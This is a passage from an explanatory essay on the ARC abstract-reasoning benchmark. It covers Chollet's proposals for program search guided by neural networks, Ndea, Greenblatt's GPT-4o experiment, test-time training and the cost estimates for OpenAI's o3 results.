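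Li and colleagues considered whether training on 400,000 puzzles was cheating on a test of learning from few examples. They answered that the real training data was the 160 hand-written programs behind the full set, and that the rest was computation, so their method was efficient in data but not in compute. That is only partly convincing, because a language model produced the variations on those programs, and the answer again depends on how one counts that model's vast pretraining.

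### Chollet's hybrid design

Chollet wants to combine the two approaches, with one guiding the other. In the 2024 talk he distinguished two kinds of abstraction, by which he meant ignoring irrelevant details to see what several cases have in common. One kind compares things by how similar they are on a continuous scale, as when someone recognises a friend's face from a new angle. The other looks for exactly the same structure, as when a programmer notices that the code for adding up prices and the code for adding up distances contain the same loop. Chollet thinks deep learning is very good at the first kind but poorly suited to the second, which he would leave to program search.

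He proposes using quick judgements of similarity to keep the search small. A chess player works through only a few lines of play move by move, using experience to choose which ones. Similarly, a neural network could suggest which primitives or partial programs to try for a given puzzle. A separate network could turn the raw grid into objects before the search starts, so that the programs deal with shapes rather than individual cells.

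For ARC, Chollet described two "maps" that a network might learn. The first places grids as points in a continuous space. The grids along a line from the input grid to the output grid would give a rough sequence of steps for a program to follow. The second places programs in a continuous space, so that the search can move towards promising ones. With either map, the network only guides the exact search, which still has to find a program that works.

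By 2025 the design included a library that grows with use. *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, The Decoder's report on a talk that year, describes a system that would extract reusable parts from large datasets, assemble them into a program for each new problem, and store any useful new part it discovered. In the toy language, the system could save "mirror, drop" as a single primitive. With 100 primitives there are 100 million four-step programs, but if the saved part shortens the solution to three steps, the search covers only about a million. However, each new part also adds an option at every step. Doubling the primitives from 100 to 200 gives 32 times as many five-step programs, so the guide has to improve as the library grows.

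Chollet had some evidence for the search half of the design. In 2020 he predicted that program synthesis would win the first ARC contest, and all the winning entries used it. By 2024 refined versions of their brute-force search solved up to 36% of the tasks, and he thought brute-force search alone could reach at least 50%. He predicted that someone would solve ARC within a few years with a system built directly on his hybrid ideas.

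There was less evidence for the guided version. *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) describes a program search, built for the 2025 contest, that used a neural network as a guide and kept training it during each task. It did better than search alone with the same number of attempts, but it solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Barbadillo considered the work unfinished, so this is weak evidence against the idea, though it does suggest that a lot has to work at once for the idea to succeed. Researchers still see a need for better search. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as inefficient and unreliable on hard synthesis problems that require searching many combinations.

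Li and colleagues favoured combining programs and neural networks more closely. They doubted that a better search or more training data for direct prediction would be enough, and suggested programs whose primitives are neural networks pretrained on core knowledge. A primitive such as "find the main object" could then tolerate noise, which a hand-written rule can't. They left open how to build such a system at scale.

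### Ndea and symbolic descent

Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea to pursue program synthesis. Its name combines the Greek words *ennoia*, for intuitive understanding, and *dianoia*, for logical reasoning. When it launched in January 2025, the company planned to use deep learning to guide the search for programs, according to McKay's *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI*. Ndea compared program synthesis to deep learning in about 2012, when deep learning was young but about to take off. According to a copy of its statement on the jobs site Zero G Talent, Ndea considers program synthesis as important as deep learning, whereas most leading laboratories regard it as a small component of general AI.

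Chollet described a more radical aim in a podcast interview in March 2026. Ndea quoted him as saying that the company was trying to build "a new branch of machine learning", an alternative to deep learning, through symbolic descent. The name refers to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by moving all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. A program can't be adjusted this way, because there is no small step from "drop" to "flip", and swapping one for the other may ruin a program that was nearly right.

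The fullest account of the plan is Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of the interview that is only as reliable as such summaries usually are. Ndea would replace a neural network's weights with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, found by a method called symbolic descent. Chollet based this on minimum description length and expected such models to need much less data, run more efficiently and generalise better. He distinguished the approach from code generation and coding agents, and put its chance of success at around 10–15%.

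It isn't clear how this fits with the earlier plan to give deep learning an equal part. Neural networks might still guide the search while the finished model is symbolic, and deep learning that guides search is described in the summary as similar to Ndea's work. According to the summary, Chollet also thinks the core of a general AI might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code that operate on a large store of knowledge. This puts him much closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson on whether a few large insights matter most.

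Ndea doesn't appear to have published a technical account of symbolic descent or a score on any ARC test. Y Combinator's *Ndea*, the start-up investor's profile of the company, lists a team of 15 and no results. One Ndea researcher, Clément Bonnet, co-wrote a paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a domain-specific language takes work to design by hand and may then be no use for other problems. Their system learns its own language and searches for programs with gradients. This is relevant to Chollet's programme, but it still uses the method that symbolic descent is meant to replace. For now, the case for symbolic descent rests on the general argument for short programs, and there is no public evidence that Ndea can find them efficiently.

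### Search without neural networks

AlexNot, a small program from 2026, shows how far search can get without a neural network. Case and Danger built it without deep learning to find out what deep learning is missing, as they describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It looks for programs that compress a puzzle's examples well, weighing errors against complexity much as minimum description length does. A nearly correct program therefore gets partial credit, which a pass-or-fail check wouldn't give. AlexNot searches by evolution, repeatedly varying its candidate programs, and hand-built pattern detectors based on core knowledge suggest what to try. It keeps several human-readable explanations for each puzzle.

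AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%), using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task at a cost of $0.000035. The result is more impressive than the percentage suggests because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Case and Danger conclude that symbolic reasoning alone can show some fluid intelligence.

They also compare the score with those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest, and say AlexNot is over 5,000 times cheaper. But those entries faced private tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The pattern detectors also contain a good deal of the programmers' own understanding of such puzzles. Chollet's test allows this because the detectors use only core knowledge, but we can't tell from the score alone how much of the work the program did and how much the programmers did.

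Neural methods can be cheap too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network from scratch in an hour and a half, without program search. It scored 44% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 for a total of 67 cents. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored only 7%, about half of AlexNot's score.

AlexNot was more useful when combined with a neural system. Case and Danger added it to NVARC, which had won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, and the pair scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. The two scores may come from different hidden sets, so the real gain may be smaller. Still, the improvement fits the finding by Li and colleagues that programs and direct prediction solve different tasks. Case and Danger present the project as an argument for such hybrids rather than for a return to purely symbolic AI. They also report that a version of AlexNot recovered known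 equations from sparse, noisy data in physics, biology and business, so the method has some use beyond coloured grids.

Other systems have scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2. Confluence Labs, a start-up that has language models write the candidate programs, reported 97.9% on the public tasks at $11.77 per task, more than 300,000 times AlexNot's cost. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks in the 2026 contest, and that the best entry, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%. AlexNot shows that explicit search can solve some of these puzzles at almost no cost, but the highest-scoring systems have had far more than hand-written detectors to guide them.

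## The 2024 argument that language models lack an ingredient

Chollet's case reached a wide audience on 11 June 2024, when he and Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. They offered $500,000 to the first team to solve 85% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and publish its code. "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed," they wrote, as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they meant a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve open-ended problems. Chollet gave his reasons in a long interview with Patel released the same day. Put in order, the argument runs:

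1. General intelligence requires the ability to acquire new skills efficiently.
2. Language models store program-like patterns and interpolate between them, but they can't assemble a new program for an unfamiliar task.
3. ARC measures that ability.
4. Scaling from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2024 raised ARC scores only from about 0% to 5%.
5. AI therefore needs a new idea, and the attention that language models attract is delaying it.

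### A detour or a missing part

The strong version of the conclusion is that language models are a detour on the way to general AI. The weak version is that they are a useful part of it, but something else must be added. Chollet made statements that support each version.

His comment to Patel that he saw language models as "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI" supports the strong version. ARC Prize similarly warned on its home page that autumn that research attention and resources were going "toward a dead end". His remark in the same interview, "We have the memory. We don't have the intelligence yet", supports the weak version. He added that intelligence without a large memory would have little to work with, and that any system that did well on ARC would probably use language models in some way. His call to "merge" deep learning with program search supports the weak version less directly,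 since the neural network that guides a search need not be a language model. His prediction that scaling up deep learning "will not lead to AGI" fits both versions, because it concerns scaling alone.

He may have used "off-ramp" to complain about how researchers spend their time, in which case he could also think that language models are a real component that has received far too much of the money. Calling them a dead end is a stronger claim, because it implies that a team could ignore them and lose nothing. If they only lack an ingredient, existing models are most of what is needed, and whoever finds the missing part can add it to them immediately.

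### Retrieving programs and writing new ones

Patel asked why a model should need to handle novelty if its training data covers nearly everything. Chollet answered that nobody can train on everything in advance, because the world keeps changing. He said that many insects survive with behaviour fixed in their genes, and that evolution would have given people a fixed program too if the human environment had been equally predictable. He also said that self-driving cars from the San Francisco area would fail in London.

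Patel then supposed that a company recorded every remote worker's screen and trained a model to do all their jobs. Chollet accepted that memorisation could automate almost anything that stays the same, but said this still wouldn't be intelligence. The first premise is hard to refute because it follows from his definition, but we can learn little from it about how much language models could change the economy. He did make one testable forecast, which was that there would be more software engineers in five years because, he said, programmers deal with novelty all the time.

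Chollet's central claim was that language models do only one of the two things people call reasoning. They recognise a type of problem, retrieve a stored method and fill in the new numbers, but he thought they couldn't build a new method out of smaller pieces when no stored one fits. He also thought that school mathematics tests, on which models scored about 95%, required only the first kind of reasoning. His best evidence was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could apply it with a shift of three or five, because examples with those numbers are common online, but failed with a shift of nine. A shift of nine is less familiar than a shift of three but no harder, so the failure suggests that the models had learned particular cases. This makes it a good kind of test, though Chollet gave no figures for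 it.

Patel's counterexample was Google's Gemini 1.5 model, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a dictionary and a grammar book for it. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data. But this reply could explain away any success, so only failures could count as evidence, and only in Chollet's favour. He gave a better answer when Patel suggested that the middle layers of a language model might be combining small programs. "Possibly. Why not?" Chollet said, but then the models should be able to solve ARC, since the solution to any ARC task is a very simple Python program. That makes the claim testable, but the test depends almost entirely on one benchmark.

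Chollet also softened the claim later in the interview. He agreed that language models generalise to some degree, because a network with a limited number of weights has to compress what it learns into reusable pieces. He put language models and program search on a single spectrum. The search programs written for ARC combined 100 to 200 primitives in long sequences, while a language model trained further on each puzzle combined millions of stored pieces in short ones. On this account, models can assemble new programs, but only shallow ones. He still thought the limit was built in, because a neural network is a continuous curve fitted to data and such curves generalise only locally. But ordinary improvements might gradually reduce a shortfall in depth, whereas a complete inability would seem to require a different kind of system.

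### ARC as evidence

Chollet told Patel that models failed at ARC purely because each task was unfamiliar. If so, people should do well because they can cope with unfamiliar tasks. Patel suspected that people had practised more than Chollet acknowledged. Anyone who has played Pong has seen a shape bounce off a wall, and scores on similar IQ puzzles have risen over the generations, perhaps because children now see more such patterns. Chollet replied that bouncing is basic physics, which he counts as core knowledge, and that children have all the core knowledge they need by age four.

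Average human scores were also lower on the harder tasks than the figure Chollet gave, which was about 85%. Mitchell traces that figure to a 2021 study at New York University, in which online workers tried forty tasks from the training set, which is easier than the evaluation sets. People average 60.2% on the public evaluation tasks, the figure Li and colleagues used for comparison. Machines were still a long way behind, but the 85% target was well above the human average on tasks of that difficulty.

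The numbers in the fourth premise come from different sets of tasks. Chollet recalled that GPT-3 scored zero when people tried it on the public tasks in 2020. GPT-4o's 5% is its semi-private score, which ARC Prize published about two weeks after the launch. It scored 9% on the public tasks. In the same round of tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% on the public tasks and 14% on the semi-private ones. Progress from scaling looks considerably less slow if one includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the same summer, than if one stops at GPT-4o.

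Patel argued that low scores can hide steady progress. On some coding problems, OpenAI had found that a model's chance of success rises steadily long before the ordinary score shows it. A model may go from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to once in a hundred, which hardly changes its score on a test that allows one or two attempts. After another one or two tenfold improvements, the score rises sharply. Chollet called it an empirical question whether ARC would follow the same pattern. One way to find out was to let a model try each puzzle thousands of times.

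### Greenblatt's experiment

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had begun this a few days before Patel recorded the interview. A colleague, Buck Shlegeris, had heard about ARC from Patel and thought language models could surely do better. Six days after the launch, Greenblatt (2024) published the results in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. The work took about six days and, by his estimate, cost around $40,000.

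Greenblatt asked GPT-4o to write a Python program that implemented the puzzle's rule, instead of asking it for the answer grid. The prompt told the model to reason first about what the rule might be and then about how to express it in code. It was about 30,000 tokens long and included several examples of careful reasoning that Greenblatt had written by hand. Each grid appeared both as an image and as text. When the input and output grids were the same size, the text also gave the coordinates of every coloured shape, and some versions listed every cell that changed between input and output.

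GPT-4o wrote 5,120 programs for each task in this way, using four versions of the prompt. Greenblatt's software ran them all on the example pairs. If fewer than 32 programs reproduced the examples, it picked the 12 whose output came closest, showed GPT-4o where that output was wrong, and asked for corrections. This produced another 3,040 programs, or 8,160 in total. The submission consisted of the three most common answers to the new input from the programs that reproduced every example.

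The results on 100 of the public evaluation tasks show how much each part contributed:

| Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1,024 from the first prompt | 25% |
| 1,024 from the best prompt | 30% |
| 2,048 from the best prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 from all four prompts | 37% |
| 5,120, plus 3,040 revisions | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Revision helped far more than generating the same number of extra programs would have. Greenblatt estimated that without revision, the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per task to reach 50%, and the first prompt 1.5 million. With only 100 tasks, the standard error was about five points. The system scored 72% on 100 of the easier training tasks, which he hadn't used to develop the method, compared with people's 85% on tasks of that kind.

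Greenblatt first presented the 50% as a record because the best earlier score was 34%, but that score came from the private set. Commenters pointed out that the system behind it had scored over 50% on the public tasks, and he agreed that he wouldn't have claimed a record had he known. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* stated that only private-set scores were official. His method was ineligible for that contest because it needed internet access and too much computing time.

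ARC Prize therefore tested it on the new semi-private set, where it scored 43%, compared with 42% on the public tasks. The drop from the original 50% to 42% doesn't mean that the first result was wrong, because this run was smaller, with 2,048 programs per task according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The close match between the two scores matters more. GPT-4o had probably seen the public tasks in training, since they are on GitHub, but if it had been recalling their answers, the system should have done much worse on the unpublished tasks.

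### Reasoning in the model or in the search

Greenblatt argued that, given his result, anyone who agrees with Chollet must give up one of three claims. The first is that solving half of these tasks requires at least a little learning on each one. The second is that picking the best of about 6,000 programs doesn't count as learning. The third is that language models never learn while they are answering. He gave up the third, and defended the second by arguing that nobody could find a solution among 6,000 random Python programs, so GPT-4o's guesses must already have been close.

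A rough calculation supports him. Choosing one item out of 8,160 supplies at most log₂ 8,160, or about 13 bits of information, while specifying a ten-step program takes about 66 bits in the earlier illustration with 100 primitives. If ARC solutions are anything like that long, most of the information in a correct program came from GPT-4o. However, the outside software also gave GPT-4o feedback on where its programs had gone wrong, and this feedback accounted for 13 of the 50 points. The calculation can't show how much of GPT-4o's contribution came from the examples and how much came from a general tendency to write programs that suit grid puzzles. Comparing the programs it writes with and without the examples could separate the two.

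Chollet saw the experiment as an instance of his own proposal. In remarks that a commenter quoted under Greenblatt's post, he said that generating many programs, running them and keeping those that work is program synthesis, here guided by a language model. This was consistent with what he had said earlier. When Patel mentioned an early version of the experiment that scored 25%, Chollet told him that adding a code interpreter was legitimate and that only training on imitations of the test would be cheating.

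Greenblatt thought this made the claim too easy to satisfy. If any system that runs Python counts as a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods, then saying that hybrids are necessary isn't very interesting. By the same logic, he wrote, evolution didn't produce intelligent software engineers, because people program much worse without an interpreter. The commenter answered that a language model could still refute the claim by taking in the puzzle and writing out the correct grid directly. Another commenter expected this to happen, with the model trained to write programs as part of its reasoning and never run them. The commenters were clearer than either Chollet or Greenblatt about what would refute the claim, and the later argument over OpenAI's o3 concerned such a case.

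In September ARC Prize gave a less generous reading. It argued that a model can only reapply memorised programs in a single pass, and becomes able to combine them when it generates many programs or reasoning steps. It also noted that Greenblatt's score rose by a constant amount with each doubling of effort, as happens with brute-force search. This is weak evidence of brute-force search, because a well-guided search can also gain steadily with each doubling. The two differ in how many attempts they need to reach a given score. GPT-4o solved a quarter of the tasks with about a thousand attempts at each, even with the worst prompt.

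Mitchell objected to the amount of search. She argued that people who are better at abstraction, such as strong chess players, need to search less. She doubted that Greenblatt's method involved any abstraction, and thought that using so much computation and hand-written guidance went against the spirit of the test.

The evidence contradicts the claim that language models can't assemble new programs at all. GPT-4o wrote working programs for about four in ten unpublished tasks. But it succeeded so rarely per attempt that it needed outside help to find the programs that worked, and Greenblatt considered its learning much less competent than a person's. These limits fit the weak version of Chollet's argument. The strong version is harder to defend, because the system got nearly all its ideas from a language model, and one person built the rest of the system in a week.

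### How well the model could see

The experiment also gave better evidence on whether language models failed at ARC because they couldn't see the grids. Chollet had dismissed this objection because small grids are easy to write out as text. But Greenblatt found GPT-4o's vision "terrible on grids". It couldn't read the colours from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12 cells and was already quite bad at 8 by 8, while ARC grids go up to 30 by 30. When he asked it to describe a fairly large grid, it often reported colours and shapes that weren't there. Patel had found it very interesting that ChatGPT failed a puzzle he and some friends gave it as a screenshot, but the model may simply have misread the picture.

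Text avoids that problem, but when a grid is written out row by row, two cells that touch vertically end up far apart in the sequence, and the solver has to reconstruct the shapes. Greenblatt suggested trying some puzzles from the text alone, without drawing the grid, to see what this is like. His extra descriptions of shapes and changes spared the model some of this reconstruction. He estimated that the first prompt would have needed about 43,000 programs per task to match what the full set of prompts achieved with 5,120. Not all of that gain came from better descriptions, since he also changed the worked examples.

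Poor perception therefore explains part, but not all, of the low scores, and Chollet was wrong to attribute them to unfamiliarity alone. GPT-4o also made frequent coding errors, such as being off by one cell, and Greenblatt thought a smart person restricted to the same text would do substantially better given enough time. He gave his method only a 60% chance of overtaking typical online workers if the next generation of models had much better vision.

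### From a missing ability to a new idea

Even if language models lacked an ingredient in 2024, adding it might not have required a new idea. Patel reported that his friends who expected general AI within a few years agreed with Chollet that scaling alone wasn't enough, but they expected developers to add deliberate reasoning through reinforcement learning within a couple of years. Chollet, however, considered adding such reasoning the "very hard and unobvious part" and scaling up the memory the easy part.

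Chollet gave less evidence for his claim that language models delay the discovery. He told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years, first by prompting the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and then by setting off a rush into language models. He said that perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. He offered no measure of that progress, and ARC didn't exist at the time. Secrecy and a narrow research agenda are also separate problems. The rule that ARC Prize winners must publish their code addresses secrecy, and would do so even if every winner used a language model.

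Others denied that progress had stalled. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, disagreed with Chollet and Knoop on this point in the episode *The ARC Prize*. Greenblatt expected larger models with suitable tools and prompts to solve ARC, as had happened with many earlier benchmarks, and gave an 80% chance that the next generation would substantially raise the scores. He also warned that work on getting good ARC scores from models might not carry over to more important tasks, so his optimism about the benchmark didn't depend on believing that it measured general intelligence. That December, ARC Prize wrote that progress was "no longer stalled", though it still called for new ideas. OpenAI announced o3's high score later that month.

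## Adapting to each task at test time: ARC-AGI-1, 2020 to 2024

The language models that Chollet criticised in June 2024 met every ARC puzzle with the same fixed weights and usually answered in one pass. The systems that went on to solve ARC-AGI-1 changed something for each puzzle. Test-time adaptation means any change that a system makes to its weights, its reasoning or its candidate programs while it works on a new task. It takes three main forms:

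- **Test-time training** changes the weights. The system trains briefly on the puzzle's own examples, which produces a slightly different network for each puzzle.
- **Program search** leaves the weights alone and changes the set of candidate programs, as in Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o.
- **Long reasoning** also leaves the weights alone. The model adapts through the steps it writes out before answering, as reasoning models do.

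ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models from one another. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the leading models of November 2026 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5%, a score Claude Fable 5 had already reached in June. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, scored 89%. The older results are still useful because they show which methods worked first and how much data and computation those methods needed.

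### Brute force, 2020 to 2023

The first public contest ran on Kaggle in 2020, with 913 teams competing for $20,000. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search over hand-written primitives. No deep-learning entry scored above 1%.

Together, the 2020 entries solved many more tasks than the winner did alone. *ARC Prize 2024* found that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team, and all of these teams used some kind of brute-force search. It concludes that combining the entries could have achieved that score. This is a little generous, because a combined system would have had to choose correctly between conflicting answers. Still, brute-force search could solve about half of the test with hardly any insight into the puzzles, so a score below 50% was weak evidence of fluid intelligence. The Foundation came to much the same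 view and made this one of its reasons for building ARC-AGI-2.

Lab42, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Davos, ran two more contests, and by the end of 2023 the top score was 33%, held by MindsAI, a team led by Jack Cole. MindsAI had started using test-time training on ARC that year. Chollet and his co-authors took the slow rise in scores as a sign that progress towards general AI had stalled, but test-time training was later behind the big gains of 2024.

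### The 2024 contest

In the 2024 ARC Prize contest, each entry had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access, to solve 100 private tasks. MindsAI raised its score to 55.5%, the highest of the 1,430 teams, but kept its code private and so couldn't win a prize. The ARChitects team took first place with 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training. Two entries tied at 40%, and one, by Agnis Liukis, relied on brute-force search. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

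*ARC Prize 2024* also states that no system that predicted the answer grid with fixed weights had scored above 11%. This can't be true of every hidden set, because it also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private tasks. The gap between about 14% and 53.5% is still large, and the two leading teams closed it with fairly small models.

A second leaderboard allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of spending on commercial models, about 1,000 times the computation available on Kaggle. Its best entry, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, almost the same score as the ARChitects. *ARC Prize 2024* says this suggests that better algorithms matter a great deal and that huge amounts of computation may be unnecessary. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards used different tasks, and the Foundation suspects that its task sets differ in difficulty.

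All four contests from 2020 to 2024 scored entries on the same 100 private tasks, and by the end the organisers had reported around 10,000 scores to entrants. Teams could learn a little about the tasks from each score, and could keep the changes that raised it and drop the rest. Small differences between the top entries may therefore reflect tuning to those tasks.

### How test-time training works

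MindsAI didn't publish its 2024 method, but Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, described a similar one in detail. They began by training Llama models on synthetic puzzles, some of them from programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written. Each test puzzle then went through five steps. Suppose it has three example pairs, A, B and C:

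1. **Make practice puzzles.** The software hides the output of C and presents A and B as the examples. It does the same with A and B hidden in turn. The correct answers to these practice puzzles are already known.
2. **Make variants.** It rotates, flips or recolours all the grids in a practice puzzle in the same way and shuffles the order of the examples. This gives up to 250 practice puzzles.
3. **Train briefly.** The model goes through the practice puzzles twice. Its original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which serves this one puzzle.
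4. **Predict under several transformations.** The model answers the real puzzle in several rotated and flipped versions, and the software turns each answer back to the original orientation.
5. **Vote.** The three most common answers under each transformation enter a final vote, and the system submits the top two.

The variants work because most ARC tasks still have a consistent rule after they are transformed. If the rule is that cells fall to the bottom, a quarter turn makes them fall to one side. All the pairs in that variant follow the new rule, so the model gets practice at inferring a rule from examples. Voting helps because a model that has found the rule should give the same answer for every variant once the transformations are undone, while mistakes are more likely to vary.

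To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using a model with 1 billion weights and 80 of the public evaluation tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the hidden output | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs instead of practice puzzles | 18 |
| No rotated, flipped or recoloured variants | 13 |
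| No test-time training | 5 |

The paper reports that test-time training raised the score from 5% to 29%. These figures look like task counts, because the paper also describes a loss of 16 tasks as a 55% drop, which is correct only if the full method solved 29 tasks. Solving 5 and 29 of the 80 tasks would give scores of about 6% and 36%. The difference between 29 and 26 tasks could be chance, but the effect of the variants is too large to be explained that way.

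That effect comes partly from the researchers knowing that rotating and recolouring the puzzles would usually do no harm. Akyürek and colleagues also tried test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based reasoning tasks that can't be rotated or recoloured. It raised the average score from 50.5%, with ordinary prompting, to 57.8%. It helped most on tasks with a regular structure, such as matching brackets, but lowered the score on evaluating logical expressions from 85.7% to 80.4%. The method is useful beyond ARC, but much of its large effect on ARC depended on the form of the puzzles.

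On all 400 public evaluation tasks, test-time training raised the score of an 8-billion-weight model from 18.3% to 47.1%. Applying it to Li and colleagues' transduction model gave 53.0%, and adding their program-writing model gave 61.9%, slightly above the human average. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize considers a system overfitted if its public and semi-private scores differ by more than ten points, and this gap was over fourteen. The researchers suggested that the semi-private tasks differ more from the training data. They had also chosen some settings using 80 of the public tasks, which may have inflated the public score a little.

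Their results also bear on whether AI needs explicit programs. Before test-time training, the model that predicted grids directly solved only 42% of the tasks that the program-writing model solved. With test-time training, it solved 73.5% of them. A network that adapted to each puzzle could therefore solve many of the tasks that had seemed to need programs. Programs still added about nine points to the combined score, so the two methods weren't interchangeable.

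*Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* calls the 2024 results "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that large amounts of data and computation do better than built-in knowledge. Chollet had wanted to reward systems that learn from little data, but the winners trained on masses of synthetic puzzles and generated many candidate answers. The objection to their use of data is hard to answer, but the objection to their use of computation is weaker for the Kaggle winners, who had about seven minutes per task on one processor. The variants were also a kind of built-in knowledge. The winner of the next contest built on the ARChitects' entry, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

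### From o1 to o3

OpenAI relied on long reasoning. It released o1-preview in September 2024, and ARC Prize tested it within a day. The model scored 18% on the semi-private tasks, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 21% on the public tasks, the same as Claude. It took 70 hours to get through the 400 public tasks, while Claude took about 30 minutes.

OpenAI had said that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. ARC Prize guessed that the model might also search through chains and backtrack as it answered. ARC Prize concluded that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and that such systems would still struggle with problems that need entirely new reasoning. That conclusion was reasonable given an 18% score, but it looked much weaker three months later.

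On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, with ARC results that the Foundation had checked. ARC Prize later called this version o3-preview to distinguish it from the product. OpenAI asked for tests at two settings, which differed in how many samples, or separate attempts, the system made at each puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
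|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Semi-private score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public score | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private task | about 335,000 | about 57 million |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%, above the 85% target. It couldn't win the prize because the model was available only over the internet and so couldn't be run on the private test. OpenAI had also trained the model on some of the public ARC tasks.

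Both settings used an average of about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. It raised the score by about 12 points, or 1.6 per doubling. Greenblatt had gained about three points per doubling with GPT-4o, but he started from a much lower score, where there was more room to improve.

The two systems differ more clearly in the number of attempts they need. o3-preview passed 85% with 1,024 samples per task, whereas *ARC Prize 2024*, in line with Knoop's earlier estimate, estimates that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs to reach that score. Each sample contained far more text than a short Python program, but not nearly enough to offset that difference, so o3-preview's attempts were much better than GPT-4o's, however the system worked.

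### Three estimates of the cost

All the published cost figures are estimates, because OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the 400 public tasks cost $6,677 at the lower setting, or about $17 each. ARC Prize gave no cost for the higher setting, but it used 172 times as much compute, and multiplying by that ratio gives around $3,000 per task.

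In March 2025 ARC Prize began estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model it considered a reasonable stand-in. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*, reported that this raised the estimate for the higher setting from about $3,000 to $30,000 per task. The estimate for the lower setting rose to about $200, a figure that *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) still used eight months later. At $200 each, the 100 semi-private tasks would have cost $20,000, twice the public leaderboard's limit.

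ARC Prize changed its estimate again in December 2025, using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. That produced the $26 and $4,560 in the table and brought the 75.7% result back within the limit. ARC Prize seems to have missed one row, since its page still lists $167 per task for the public set at the lower setting. At $80 per million tokens, the figure would be about $22.

The estimates rose tenfold and fell again while the computation stayed the same, and none of them shows what OpenAI spent. How quickly ARC became cheaper therefore depends on which estimate is the starting point. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per task, according to the *Addendum*. That is about one-fiftieth of the current estimate for o3-preview and about one four-hundredth of the earlier $200 estimate. For comparison, Chollet said that ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

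### What Chollet guessed about the method

In the Foundation's analysis of o3, Chollet said he was speculating about how the system worked, and suggested that it searched for a program written in ordinary language. Each chain of reasoning would be a set of instructions for solving the puzzle, which the model would both write and carry out. Another model would evaluate possible chains and steer the search towards promising ones. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which looks ahead through a branching tree of moves.

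This would make o3 a version of the guided program search he had long recommended, with two differences. Its programs would be instructions in ordinary language, which a computer can't run and check against the examples, so the system depends on another model's judgement, which may fail on unfamiliar problems. He also thought o3 relied on reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

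Six or 1,024 separate attempts of similar length, followed by a vote, would explain the published figures without a tree search, though the figures don't rule out a search within each attempt. Outsiders knew only the number of samples and tokens, the scores, and OpenAI's statement that it had trained the model on some ARC tasks. In April 2025 ARC Prize still described its explanations of o3's performance as speculative.

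### The o3 that OpenAI released

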